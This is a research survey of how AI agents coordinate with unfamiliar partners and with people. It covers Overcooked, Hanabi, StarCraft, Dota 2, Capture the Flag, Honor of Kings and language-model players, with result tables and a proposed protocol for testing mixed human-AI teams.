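An agent can fail with a stranger even if their conventions do not clash. In Overcooked, for example, the stranger may leave a plate somewhere the agent has never seen one. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that such unfamiliar situations explain most of the failures in the game.

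To test this, they trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and ten more that started their games from unusual situations. They collected these situations by pairing the agents with one another and saving every tenth state. They repeated this ten times during training, but each agent still trained only with itself.

| Layout | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play |
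|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two layouts had almost no gap to begin with, so they cannot show whether a method helps agents work with new partners. Varied starts nearly closed the gap in Forced Coordination and more than halved it in Counter Circuit, which is strong evidence that unfamiliar situations cause much of the gap. But Coordination Ring still had a gap of 71 points, or more than three soups. The agents also did not train fully independently, because they all drew their starting situations from a shared pool that their future partners had helped to create.

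Carroll and colleagues considered this explanation in 2019 but thought it unlikely, because their planning program, which can calculate a plan from any situation, also did badly when paired with an imitation of a person. However, they could test the program on only two layouts. They also accepted that training on enough different situations might recover most of the lost score, and the 2025 results largely support this.

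Some evidence also suggests that conventions matter in Coordination Ring. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) analysed 5,000 observations from games in this layout between people and an agent trained on varied conventions. In 2,349 of them (47%), the play matched one particular convention with a probability above one half. This fits the large gap that remained in Coordination Ring after varied starts.

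In OvercookedV2, a benchmark by Gessler and colleagues, the cooks have different information. In some kitchens only one cook can see which recipe to make. Depending on the layout, that cook can press a button that reveals the recipe to the other for a small penalty, use feedback from deliveries to agree on signals during the game, or show the recipe by starting to cook it. Each cell below gives the self-play score, then the cross-play score. Wrong deliveries lose points, so scores can be negative.

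| How to share the recipe | Ordinary self-play | Varied starts | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Agree on signals during the game | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| Start cooking | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |

Varied starts helped a good deal in the third kitchen, but large gaps remained in all three. Fictitious Co-Play had the best cross-play scores in the first two, though these were low. Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small set of training partners, so Fictitious Co-Play might do better if it had more.

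### Strangers in a StarCraft army

In larger teams, only some members may be strangers. Research on *ad hoc teamwork* usually trains one agent to join team-mates it does not know. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) extends this to several newcomers at once.

A three-player game shows why it isn't enough to copy one good newcomer. Each player picks 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one player picks 1. One player is unfamiliar and picks 1 a third of the time. The other two are newcomers. If they follow the same policy independently, their best option is also to pick 1 a third of the time, and the team wins 4/9 of its games. If one newcomer always picks 0 and the other always picks 1, the team wins whenever the unfamiliar player picks 0, which is 2/3 of the time.

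To measure how well agents from different StarCraft teams play together, Wang and colleagues trained teams with VDN, QMIX, independent Q-learning, IPPO and MAPPO. They then built armies with some soldiers from one team and the rest from another, trying every possible split. The table gives average reward out of 20.

| Method | 5 Marines v 6: own team | 5 Marines v 6: mixed with other methods | 10 Marines v 11: own team | 10 Marines v 11: mixed with other methods |
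|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | 17.2 | 10.6 | 19.9 | 18.1 |
| QMIX | 17.9 | 11.1 | 19.9 | 18.3 |
| IPPO | 16.7 | 10.4 | 19.0 | 17.6 |
| MAPPO | 18.8 | 9.8 | 19.9 | 17.1 |

In the smaller battle, MAPPO scored highest of the four with its own team and lowest in mixed armies. Its mixed-army score of 9.8 may reflect few wins, since random play earns about as much in one SMAC battle. Mixing armies lowered scores much less in the battle with ten Marines.

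These battles probably overstate how much mixing agents from separately trained teams usually hurts performance. Wang and colleagues chose tasks where such agents worked together badly, and dropped others where mixing made little difference, including eight Marines against eight and six Hydralisks against eight Zealots. Winning those battles may not require a shared convention, or the teams may have been too weak for conflicting conventions to affect the results.

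Their own method, POAM, gives each newcomer a network that summarises its team-mates' behaviour from what the newcomer has seen so far. In training, this network learns to predict what the team-mates observe and do. The newcomer's policy, trained with a form of IPPO, uses the summary to adapt. POAM finished with higher rewards in three of five tasks than IPPO newcomers that trained in the same mixed teams without such a network, and with about the same rewards in the other two. Both did worse with team-mates trained from new random seeds, but POAM still clearly outperformed IPPO in three tasks.

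Two follow-ups, *Sequence Modeling for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) and *Shapley Machine* (2025), use unfamiliar partners trained with the same five learning methods. This makes results easier to compare, but an agent that works well with all of these partners may still fail with a human or scripted teammate.

Few of the best-known results in StarCraft and Dota 2 come from tests with unfamiliar partners. Gessler and colleagues note that research on new partners has mainly used Hanabi and Overcooked. In the main SMAC comparisons of QMIX, MAPPO and rival methods, each agent plays with the team-mates it trained with. AlphaStar has no team-mates, and when OpenAI Five played the professionals, copies of the same program controlled all five heroes. OpenAI could have mixed heroes controlled by OpenAI Five and Rerun in one team, but in its published results the two only play against each other.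 OpenAI did put people on teams with heroes controlled by its program, but Carroll and colleagues point out that such a team may win through the program's individual skill.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The best recent result in Hanabi comes from raising one setting of IPPO, the *entropy coefficient*. Many policy methods give an agent a bonus during training for keeping its choices varied, and this coefficient sets the size of the bonus. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) found that a much larger bonus than usual makes separate training runs learn compatible policies.

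They explain it with a three-action game. Two players score 2 if both choose the first action or both choose the second, and −2 if one chooses the first and the other chooses the second. If either player chooses the third action, they score 1. With a partner who chooses at random, the first two actions earn 0.33 on average and the third earns 1. In ordinary training, a small accidental preference for the first action can grow until both players always choose it. A large bonus for varied actions keeps such preferences from growing, so the third action stays the most likely. After training, the agent always takes its most likely action, which recovers some of the score lost to variety.

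Forkel and colleagues prove that if the policy is a simple table of probabilities, a large enough bonus makes every run converge to the same policy. In Hanabi, IPPO with a bonus coefficient of 0.05 achieved nearly perfect cross-play between seeds and beat all the earlier specialised methods, including Other-Play. In Overcooked, cross-play could keep improving as the coefficient rose to 0.5, while earlier work had used at most 0.1.

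The method does not solve the lever game. With a random partner, a lever with a reward of 1 yields 0.1 on average and the 0.9 lever yields 0.09, so agents trained with a large bonus are least likely to choose the 0.9 lever. Forkel and colleagues report a similar failure in Yokai, another cooperative game, where a bonus large enough to make all the runs agree produced a very poor policy. Larger values are still easy to try, and Wang and colleagues' search for MAPPO in StarCraft stopped at 0.07.

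Other new methods try to give agents broader experience or help them understand what their partner is doing. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, argue that training with varied partners is often not enough, and block off parts of the game in training to produce a wider range of imperfect partners. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) has agents infer their partner's intent and adapt to it. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, have agents estimate the location and tendencies of a partner they cannot see. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, train agents to attend to the same conspicuous objects. All four papers report better results with new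 partners, but the inventors ran the comparisons themselves, as with the variants of QMIX.

Language models can play a game from a description, without training on it, but they also invent conventions. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested them on a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light, which loses no points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. Without an agreed meaning for the light, removing the wall is the better choice because it guarantees a net gain of 5 points.

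Most of the leading models used the light anyway. Gemini 3 Pro consistently switched it on for a cat, and in one game GPT-5.2 interpreted the same signal as a dog. Each model's written reasoning described its choice as the natural one. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, usually removed the wall. More reasoning made some models better and others worse, so greater general ability does not reliably help. Most of the tests used models about a year old.

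Hayler and colleagues then gave the models a short written principle telling them to avoid any signal that could be swapped for an equivalent one. With this principle, the models consistently removed the wall. It reduced failures in six of nine small games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But in games where the players had time to work out a convention together, the principle made the models keep choosing the safe option instead.

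## Putting people and AI on the same team

People are unfamiliar partners for an agent too, and they have opinions about the game. A person can feel useless after a win because the agents did everything, or want to play again after a loss. A full test of an AI team-mate therefore covers whether the team wins, what the person contributes, and what the person thinks of the agents.

### Why one number is not enough

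Suppose a researcher compares two sets of four agents in a game with five heroes a side. Each set plays many games with a person as the fifth player, always against the same opponents. Each set also plays with a fifth hero that stands still in its base, to show how much the person adds. All the figures in this table are invented.

| | Agents A (invented) | Agents B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Wins with the person | 60% | 50% |
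| Wins with an idle fifth hero | 58% | 30% |
| The person's rating of the agents, from 1 to 5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Set A wins more often, but the person adds only 2 percentage points to its win rate, compared with 20 for set B. A is the better choice for somebody who only wants to win, although B makes much better use of a human partner. The other two rows do not determine the ratings, since some players enjoy having strong team-mates who win the game for them and would prefer A.

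Games also record personal statistics, such as kills and gold. These are easy to collect, but agents can let a person take more kills and gold without helping the team.

### OpenAI Five with human team-mates

OpenAI Five trained only with copies of itself, but it could also control some of a team's heroes while people controlled the rest. OpenAI presented this cooperative mode at the event where OpenAI Five beat OG. The developers had considered a cooperative match at The International the year before, but had assumed it would require special training. They were surprised by how well the program did without any.

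The commentator known as Sheever said that Viper, a hero controlled by the program, died trying to help her after she had made a mistake. "He believed in me", she said, adding that human team-mates seldom did. Her story shows why a player's opinion and the team's result need separate measurements, because a hero that follows a person into a bad fight may please that person but lose the team a hero. It doesn't show that the program was responding to her as a person, since a hero trained with copies of itself may have learned that a team-mate who starts a fight usually has a good reason.

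The public could try the cooperative mode during OpenAI Arena in April 2019. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, 18,689 people played in cooperative mode and 15,019 in competitive mode. Engadget quotes OpenAI's totals of 30,937 players and 35,466 cooperative games, nearly five times the number of competitive games. If these counts are consistent, about 2,800 people tried both modes.

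OpenAI's summary of the weekend gives a win rate for the competitive games but only a total for the cooperative ones. A cooperative win rate would have been hard to interpret anyway because if both sides had heroes controlled by the program, for example, half of the teams would win however badly people and program worked together. OpenAI also reported that testers felt supported, learned from the program and had fun, but gave no ratings and no comparison with human team-mates. The cooperative mode therefore shows that people could play alongside OpenAI Five and that some enjoyed it, but not whether the program adapted to them or helped them more than another person would have.

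### Capture the Flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) ran a more controlled test with a version of the shooting game Quake III Arena, described in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*. Two teams, usually of two players each, try to take the flag from the other team's base and carry it back to their own. Players can *tag* opponents to send them back to their base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. The game generates a new map for each match, so players cannot rely on memorised routes.

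The agents had much less shared information than OpenAI Five's heroes. Each saw only its own first-person view, an 84-by-84-pixel image, and chose its own actions 15 times a second. They had no channel for sending each other messages.

Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 agents together. For each training game, the system picked one agent at random and three others, favouring those of similar skill, and split the four randomly into two teams. Each agent therefore played with many partners over about 450,000 games. Each agent also had its own rewards for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. When one agent was clearly weaker than another, it copied the stronger agent's network, rewards and training settings, and the system then changed some of these values at random. This process selected rewards that led to wins, so nobody had to set them by hand.

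Forty people with experience of such games took part in five tournaments of eight players. Each person played two warm-up games against scripted bots and then seven games in randomly mixed teams of people and agents. They did not know which players were agents, and they could not talk to one another. Pairs of people captured 16 fewer flags per game on average than pairs of agents. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a partner, and these mixed teams had a 5% chance of winning.

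Jaderberg and colleagues took this as a sign that the agents could cooperate with people they had never met. But the result is also what one would expect if each player simply contributed a fixed amount of skill. Their own rating system assumes exactly this. It adds up the ratings of a team's members and gives the team a chance of winning of

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is the team's total rating minus the opponents'. Two equal pairs of agents each win half the time. If replacing one agent with a person cuts this to 5%, the person's rating must be about 511 points lower than the agent's. Replacing both agents doubles the gap to 1,023 points, and the chance of winning falls to about 0.3%. In a small tournament, a pair of people would then probably never win. Better evidence of cooperation would be a mixed team that wins more often than its members' ratings predict.

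A task without opponents would also help. Jaderberg and colleagues had pairs of identical agents collect flags on an otherwise empty map. Their main agents brought back 37 flags per match, compared with 14 for scripted bots and 9 for agents trained in self-play with the game's standard points. Replacing one of the two agents with a person would show how well the person and the agent divide the work, since good aim wouldn't affect the score, although quick navigation still would.

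Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues report in *Capture the Flag* (2019) that participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players. This may be the most interesting result, because the participants had played with both kinds of partner without knowing which was which. However, the account does not give the ratings or the wording of the question. Participants may also have given higher ratings to whoever helped them win.

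The agents' quick reactions do not fully explain their success. They tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for people. They hit with 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for people. Jaderberg and colleagues then trained agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. Strong human players still won only 21% of games against them, and intermediate players won 12%.

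People did better when they could practise and talk. Two professional game testers played against the same pair of undelayed agents for hours. On a fixed map, they drew diagrams of the agents' usual routes, planned ways around them, and could win consistently after six hours. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of games, even after 12 hours of practice. Single games among players who don't know each other and can't talk are therefore weak evidence of how well people could play with such agents after getting to know them.

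### Exchanging commands in Honor of Kings

Honor of Kings is a mobile game from Tencent that closely resembles Dota 2. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a system, which later work calls Wukong, that could play 40 heroes and beat top human players. The researchers trained it first with fixed line-ups and later with random ones, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Wukong had learned to win with copies of itself, and its overall strategy differed so much from people's that human team-mates found it hard to follow.

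Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*, gave the agents a way to exchange commands with people. Players already coordinate by dragging signals onto a small map. The system converts each signal into a place (one of 144 squares), something to do there, and a time limit of 20 seconds. People complete about 80% of such plans within that time. One network learned from recordings of expert games to propose the kind of commands a person would give, and another learned to carry commands out. A third, the *selector*, estimates which command is worth most to each agent, so an agent can turn down a bad one. If an agent accepts a person's command, it goes to the chosen place but decides for itself what to do there.

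The game's provider recruited 30 experienced players, half from the top 1% and half from the top 30%. Each played 20 games teamed with four agents. The stronger players also played in teams with two or three people. The players knew their team-mates were agents but not which of three types they had. The first type followed its own plans and exchanged no commands, the second picked commands at random, and the third used the selector. The opponents were always five agents of the first type. Gao and colleagues also slowed the agents' reactions from 193 to 320 milliseconds to bring them closer to human reaction times. The table shows the teams' win rates.

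| Agents | One ordinary player | One strong player | Two strong players | Three strong players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commands | 23% | 42% | 26% | 8% |
| Random choice of command | 5% | 28% | 18% | 3% |
| Selector | 37% | 54% | 39% | 18% |

A team of five agents that exchange no commands would win half its games against an identical team. Replacing one agent with a strong human player lowered the win rate to 42%, and replacing it with an ordinary player lowered it to 23%. When the player and the agents exchanged well-chosen commands, teams with a strong player recovered the loss and teams with an ordinary player recovered about half of it. Agents that obeyed people's commands indiscriminately did worse than agents that ignored them.

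The selector's benefit is probably real, because the selector came first in all four kinds of team. The 12-point gain for strong players would be weak evidence on its own. If each player's 20 games were evenly divided among the three types, each figure for a single player comes from about 100 games, and the gain has a standard error of 7 points. The experiment does not separate the value of listening to people from that of sending them commands, because the agents in the first row did neither.

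The agents with the selector followed 73% of the strong players' commands, and the strong players followed 79% of the agents' commands and 75% of each other's. On a scale from 1 to 5, ordinary players gave the agents with the selector an overall rating of 4.3, compared with 2.7 for agents without commands and 1.3 for agents that chose commands at random. Strong players' ratings were similar. People rated the random agents slightly higher than those without commands for responding to commands, but much lower overall. Gao and colleagues conclude that players want collaboration, but not as much as they want to win. The random agents' senseless commands to their human teammates may also have lowered their ratings.

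### Helping a person get what they want

*Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 30 players about their main goals, and the results suggest that winning does not always matter most to them. More players chose a high MVP score, the game's mark for individual performance, than chose victory. They also wanted to take part in more of the action, have more spectacular moments and collect more resources.

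Rewarding an agent whenever its human partner achieves one of these goals, the obvious way to train it to help, failed in simulated games where an imitation of a strong player took the person's place. The agents followed the imitation around for the whole game and won far less often, because they were rewarded for successes that the player would have had without them. Capture the Flag agents had also gone through a phase of following their team-mates, but mostly stopped as they improved.

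Gao and colleagues solved this by subtracting what the person would have achieved with ordinary agents. They first trained a network to predict this baseline, V₀(s), in each state s. The *human gain* from an agent's action a is then

Δ(s, a) = E[G | s, a] − V₀(s),

where G is the person's total future score on the chosen goals. Suppose a player can expect to collect 6 more resources with ordinary agents. If an agent leaves a valuable monster for the player and raises this to 7, the gain is 1. If the agent merely follows the player and the expectation stays at 6, the gain is 0. Training encourages actions with a positive gain, alongside those that help the team win. Half of the training games had only agents, so that they would not forget how to play.

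Fifteen players from the top 1% and 15 from the top 30% then each played 20 games, some with the original Wukong agents and some with the retrained ones, without knowing which they had.

| | Strong players: Wukong | Strong players: retrained | Ordinary players: Wukong | Ordinary players: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
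| Spectacular moments | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Share in the team's action | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources | 5.30 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.80 |
| Rating of the experience (1–5) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |

With the retrained agents, players achieved more of their own goals and enjoyed the games more, but their teams won slightly less often. The fall in win rate is uncertain. If players divided their games equally, each group's win rate with each kind of agent comes from 150 games. Combining the two groups gives 43% with Wukong and 38% with the retrained agents, a difference of about 5 percentage points with a standard error of 4. The simulated games, 10,000 for each kind of agent, also showed a small fall, so helping people probably does make teams win slightly less often. These win rates are not comparable with those from 2023, because the opposing team was different.

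People's personal scores rose because the agents made room for them, for instance by giving up monsters, so the higher scores do not mean that people contributed more to winning. An ordinary player with the retrained agents had a higher MVP score than a strong player with Wukong, but won 30% of games, compared with 52% for the strong player.

The ratings may also be somewhat too favourable. Gao and colleagues told participants beforehand that the agents would help them achieve their individual goals, which probably led people to judge the agents by that standard. Only one kind of agent had trained to meet it. The rating scale described a 3 as close to playing with human team-mates, but nobody in the experiment had any, so participants had to compare the agents with their memories of other games. Still, a rise of more than one point in both groups is large, and some players complained that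 Wukong ignored them.

### A good score with an unpopular partner

In Hanabi, people's preferences differed sharply even when their scores did not. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules, with an agent trained with Other-Play to work with strangers. Each of 29 adults played three games with each agent, without knowing which was which. About half started with each.

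The researchers expected Other-Play to score higher and to be more popular. They found no significant difference in score (p = 0.71), and people preferred SmartBot on nearly every question, including trust, teamwork and how well they understood their partner. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* reports that people disliked the learned agent even when the team did well. With so few participants, the researchers could have missed a modest difference in score, but such a difference could hardly explain so clear a preference.

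Scores rose significantly from the first set of games to the second, whichever partner came first. If everyone had started with Other-Play, this improvement would have looked like an advantage for SmartBot.

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment to find what does predict people's preferences. For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, they had 241 people play Hanabi with a selection of eight agents, from one that moved at random to several strong learned ones. The score that a person and an agent achieved together predicted the person's preference only weakly. Better predictors were the variety of the agent's actions and how often it made obviously good or bad moves, such as discarding a card it knew it could play. Researchers can measure these in games between agents and use the results to choose candidates before recruiting people.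 Tests with people are still necessary, because a correlation in Hanabi may not hold in a fast game where nobody has time to study each move.

### A protocol for mixed teams

The procedure below combines the strengths of these experiments and fills some of their gaps.

1. Before the first game, write down the measures and the comparison that will decide the result. Include the team's win rate or score, the person's contribution, and the person's opinion. Use an existing questionnaire where possible, such as the cooperation scales that *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) tested on data from 409 people.

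2. Include a human team-mate as a control. This person should have about the same skill as the participant, take the agent's place, and face the same opponents. In one of the experiments behind those scales, 94 people each played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned one. Without the human games, a rating of 4 out of 5 shows only that people preferred one agent to another.

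3. Hide the team-mate's identity. Turn off voice chat, give everyone the same signals, and slow the agents' reactions to a human level. At the end, ask participants whether they think each partner was a person. If most guess correctly, the blinding failed. If the agents are too easy to recognise, at least hide which version is playing, and do not announce that one of them will be helpful.

4. Start with practice games and balance the order of partners. Three kinds of partner can appear in six orders, and an equal number of people should get each.

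5. Recruit players of different skill, including beginners, and report each group separately. Every Honor of Kings participant was in the top 30%, and even within that range the same silent agents won 23% of games with one group and 42% with the other.

6. Measure the person's contribution by replacement. Run the same team with an idle player and with another copy of the agent in the person's place. Report kills, gold and similar statistics separately.

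7. Calculate how many games the comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 15 points between two win rates near 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 175 games with each partner. A difference of 5 points takes about 1,570. At ten games per partner, that means 157 participants, and somewhat more because games by the same person are not independent.

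8. Collect ratings after every game and a direct comparison at the end. Report the ratings for won and lost games separately, to see whether people simply like winning. Count the games that people abandon, because those who dislike a partner may leave before rating it.

9. Keep some people with the same partner for many more games. The Capture the Flag testers needed hours to work out how their opponents moved, and a person may need just as long to learn what to expect from an agent on their own side.

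## Using language models as players

Agents trained in SMAC or Dota 2 use only what they have learned by playing, while a language model, a neural network trained to predict text, brings general knowledge. It can use the written rules of a game it has never played, it may already have information about which StarCraft units beat which, and it can explain a plan to a person or another model in ordinary sentences. Language models can also help trained agents without playing themselves. For example, Bae and colleagues had one write a message protocol. The most obvious weakness of language models as players is that they respond slowly.

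### How much of a game passes during one reply

OpenAI Five made 7.5 decisions per second for each hero. If a language model needed five seconds to reply, each hero would miss about 37 chances to act, and the team of five would miss nearly 190.

Five seconds is slow for a recent model, but not extremely slow. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ROAR*, measured how long several models took to choose an action from a short text and a screenshot. The median was 1.5 seconds for GPT-5.4 and 3.2 seconds for Gemini-3.1 Pro, enough time for about 11 and 24 Dota decisions respectively. They had turned off the models' extended reasoning, which would have taken longer.

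### What researchers take out of the game

Most experiments make the game easier for the model in one or more of four ways.

One way to use a language model as a player is to turn the game into text. A program reads the state of the game and lists, for example, the player's resources, units and buildings and the enemies in view. The model then doesn't have to find anything on a screen, but it may lose information about where things are.

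Researchers can also let the model give high-level orders to a scripted controller. The model writes "build a photon cannon", and the script finds a place for it and sends a worker. If scripts also control the soldiers, the model never has to focus fire or kite, the skills SMAC tests.

Pausing the game until every model has answered removes the time pressure. SMAC waits for its agents in the same way, and Wang and colleagues list several tests that do this, including TeamCraft, which is set in Minecraft. They class MineLand, another Minecraft environment, as only partly real-time.

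A language model can also write a program that plays the game. The program reacts in milliseconds, so the match can run at full speed. But the model has to foresee what the program will need, and once the match has begun, the model cannot talk to a partner or change the plan.

### A single commander in StarCraft II

*Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (Ma, Mi and colleagues, 2023) introduced TextStarCraft II, which combines text with high-level orders. Simple rules shorten each observation, and the model receives K of them at a time. It then describes the situation, guesses the opponent's strategy and decides what to do. Another program searches the answer for K valid orders and queues them, and the game carries out one per step. With K = 10, the model has to answer only once every ten steps.

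Ma and colleagues tested models from that time against the game's built-in opponent at level 5 of 10. GPT-4 Turbo won 12 of 20 games, GPT-3.5 Turbo won 11, Gemini Pro won 5 and Claude 2.1 won 3. The instructions mattered as much as the choice of model. When the prompt led GPT-3.5 Turbo through an overview, an analysis and a plan, it won half its games at level 5 and all of them at level 3. With a simple prompt, it won none at level 5 and a quarter at level 3, and it built workers and basic soldiers but made few upgrades and did little long-term planning.

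Qwen 1.8B, a much smaller model trained on records of GPT-3.5's games, played people in real time on home computers. It won all ten games against a beginner, five of ten against a player in the Gold league, and none against a Grandmaster or a professional. This shows that a language model can keep up with a live match if it is small and scripts handle the fast actions. Ten games against one Gold player give only a rough estimate of its level.

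None of these results concerns teamwork, because TextStarCraft II has a single commander, as AlphaStar does.

### Several models in one army

*LLM-PySC2* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2024) divides the work among several agents that send each other written messages. A Commander decides where the army should go, and Combat Groups control the soldiers. A Developer decides what to produce, and a Builder decides where to put buildings. The game pauses until the agents reply, up to a time limit.

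The researchers could also merge some of these jobs. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's win rates in complete games, with 12 games for each figure.

| Who plays | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander and Developer only, with simple orders | 100% | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| Separate Combat Groups control the soldiers | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| A separate Builder places the buildings | 75% | 17% | 0% | 0% |

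Adding agents made the results much worse, but the added agents also had harder jobs, so the table does not show that poor teamwork was the cause. The Builder, for example, had to give exact coordinates and often chose dangerous or impossible places. A researcher could separate the two possible causes by giving a single agent the same detailed controls and comparing its results with the team's.

The small battles have a similar problem. No model won a game with three Stalkers against three Zealots, because the models left the Stalkers standing still while the Zealots hit them. Li and colleagues assigned soldiers to agents in groups, so one agent probably commanded all three Stalkers, which would make this a failure of tactics rather than coordination. A battle with two Stalkers and three Zealots on each side gives a better example of failed coordination. The agent commanding the Stalkers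 sometimes had them run away, and the Zealots left behind died sooner.

Communication did not reliably help. The agents sent each other a lot of irrelevant and false information, and they tended to believe whatever they received. A good team-mate would consider what the sender could have seen. For example, if a Combat Group on the far side of the map reports that the base is safe, the Commander should ask how the group knows.

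These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Their mistakes are still a useful list of things to check for in newer ones.

### What happens when the game does not wait

ROAR, from October 2026, is a shooting game that researchers can run with or without pauses. In its cooperative level, four agents have five minutes to collect coins while gun turrets fire at them. Each agent sees the game from its own character's position, and the agents cannot send messages.

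In the real-time version, the game advances one step every 250 or 40 milliseconds. If an agent has an action ready, its character carries it out for that step; otherwise it does nothing. The table shows scores on the cooperative level, where the maximum is 1.

| Player | Median reply time | Game paused | 250 ms steps | 40 ms steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
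| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 s | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-3.5 27B | 0.2 s | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.06 s | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Hand-written bot | almost none | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Gemini-3.1 Pro was by far the best player when the game paused for its responses. At 40 milliseconds per step, it did worse than Qwen-3.5 27B, a weaker model that answered about 15 times as fast. Gemma-4 E4B was the fastest model but scored almost nothing, so speed alone was not enough. The hand-written bot beat every model in real time.

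Part of this drop in score comes from the rule that a character does nothing while it waits for the model's reply. At 3.2 seconds per reply, Gemini-3.1 Pro can choose about 93 actions in five minutes. If each action lasts 40 milliseconds, its character is active for less than four seconds. A script that kept walking towards the chosen coin would probably recover much of the lost score, so the score of 0.04 does not measure how well the model can plan or cooperate in real time.

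Slow replies also hurt an agent that plays alone. In a similar single-player level, Gemini-3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.93 to 0.16. To see the effect of delay more clearly, Wang and colleagues delayed replies from one model, Qwen-3.5 27B, with 250-millisecond steps.

| Added delay | Four agents together | One agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| 0.25 s | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 1 s | 0.09 | 0.21 |
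| 3 s | 0.02 | 0.14 |

Because the model is the same throughout, this is strong evidence that delay itself lowers the score. With three extra seconds of delay, the lone agent kept 45% of its score and the team kept 11%. Wang and colleagues argue that teams are especially sensitive to delay because their members must coordinate their timing. The figures fit this explanation, although other differences between the two levels may also have contributed to the gap.

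Delay also affects whether one central controller outperforms separate agents. When a single copy of Gemini-3.1 Pro received all four views and chose all four actions, the team did better than separate agents in the paused game. But the median reply time rose from 3.2 to 4.9 seconds, and with 40-millisecond steps the advantage largely disappeared. Anyone who uses a central controller to check whether a task requires coordination should therefore pause the game, or at least give both arrangements the same reply time.

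### Good players that coordinate badly

Collab-Overcooked, released in 2025, tests language models in the Overcooked kitchen. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) consider this and similar tests too short and too narrowly defined. Their own test, ALEM, takes place in a Minecraft-like world where a team explores, makes tools and fights monsters for up to 10,000 steps. The models receive text descriptions of the world and can send messages and keep private notes.

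ALEM adds tasks that need more than one agent. In some, several agents must act on the same target at the same step. In others, one agent starts a job and a team-mate must finish it within a short time. The game draws new tasks for every episode, so a team cannot memorise who does what.

Agents also have specialities. A specialist always succeeds at its own kind of job, while other agents succeed with probability 1 − α. In the Hard setting, α is 0.9, so a non-specialist needs ten attempts on average. Fetching the specialist is worthwhile if it takes the team less effort than nine extra attempts, but an agent can judge this only if it tracks where its team-mates are and what they can do.

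Tessera and colleagues tested teams of copies of one model, and scored ordinary tasks and coordination tasks separately. These are the results in the Hard setting, as percentages of the maximum reward, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Ordinary tasks | Coordination tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 13.8 (11.2–16.6) | 17.5 (13.5–21.5) |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 (8.0–15.3) | 4.2 (2.0–6.6) |

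GPT-5.4 and Gemini were about equally good at ordinary tasks, but GPT-5.4 earned only a quarter as much from coordination. Counting friendly actions would not have revealed this gap, because over all its games GPT-5.4's agents traded items more often than Gemini's (49 times against 29 on average), though they revived fallen team-mates half as often.

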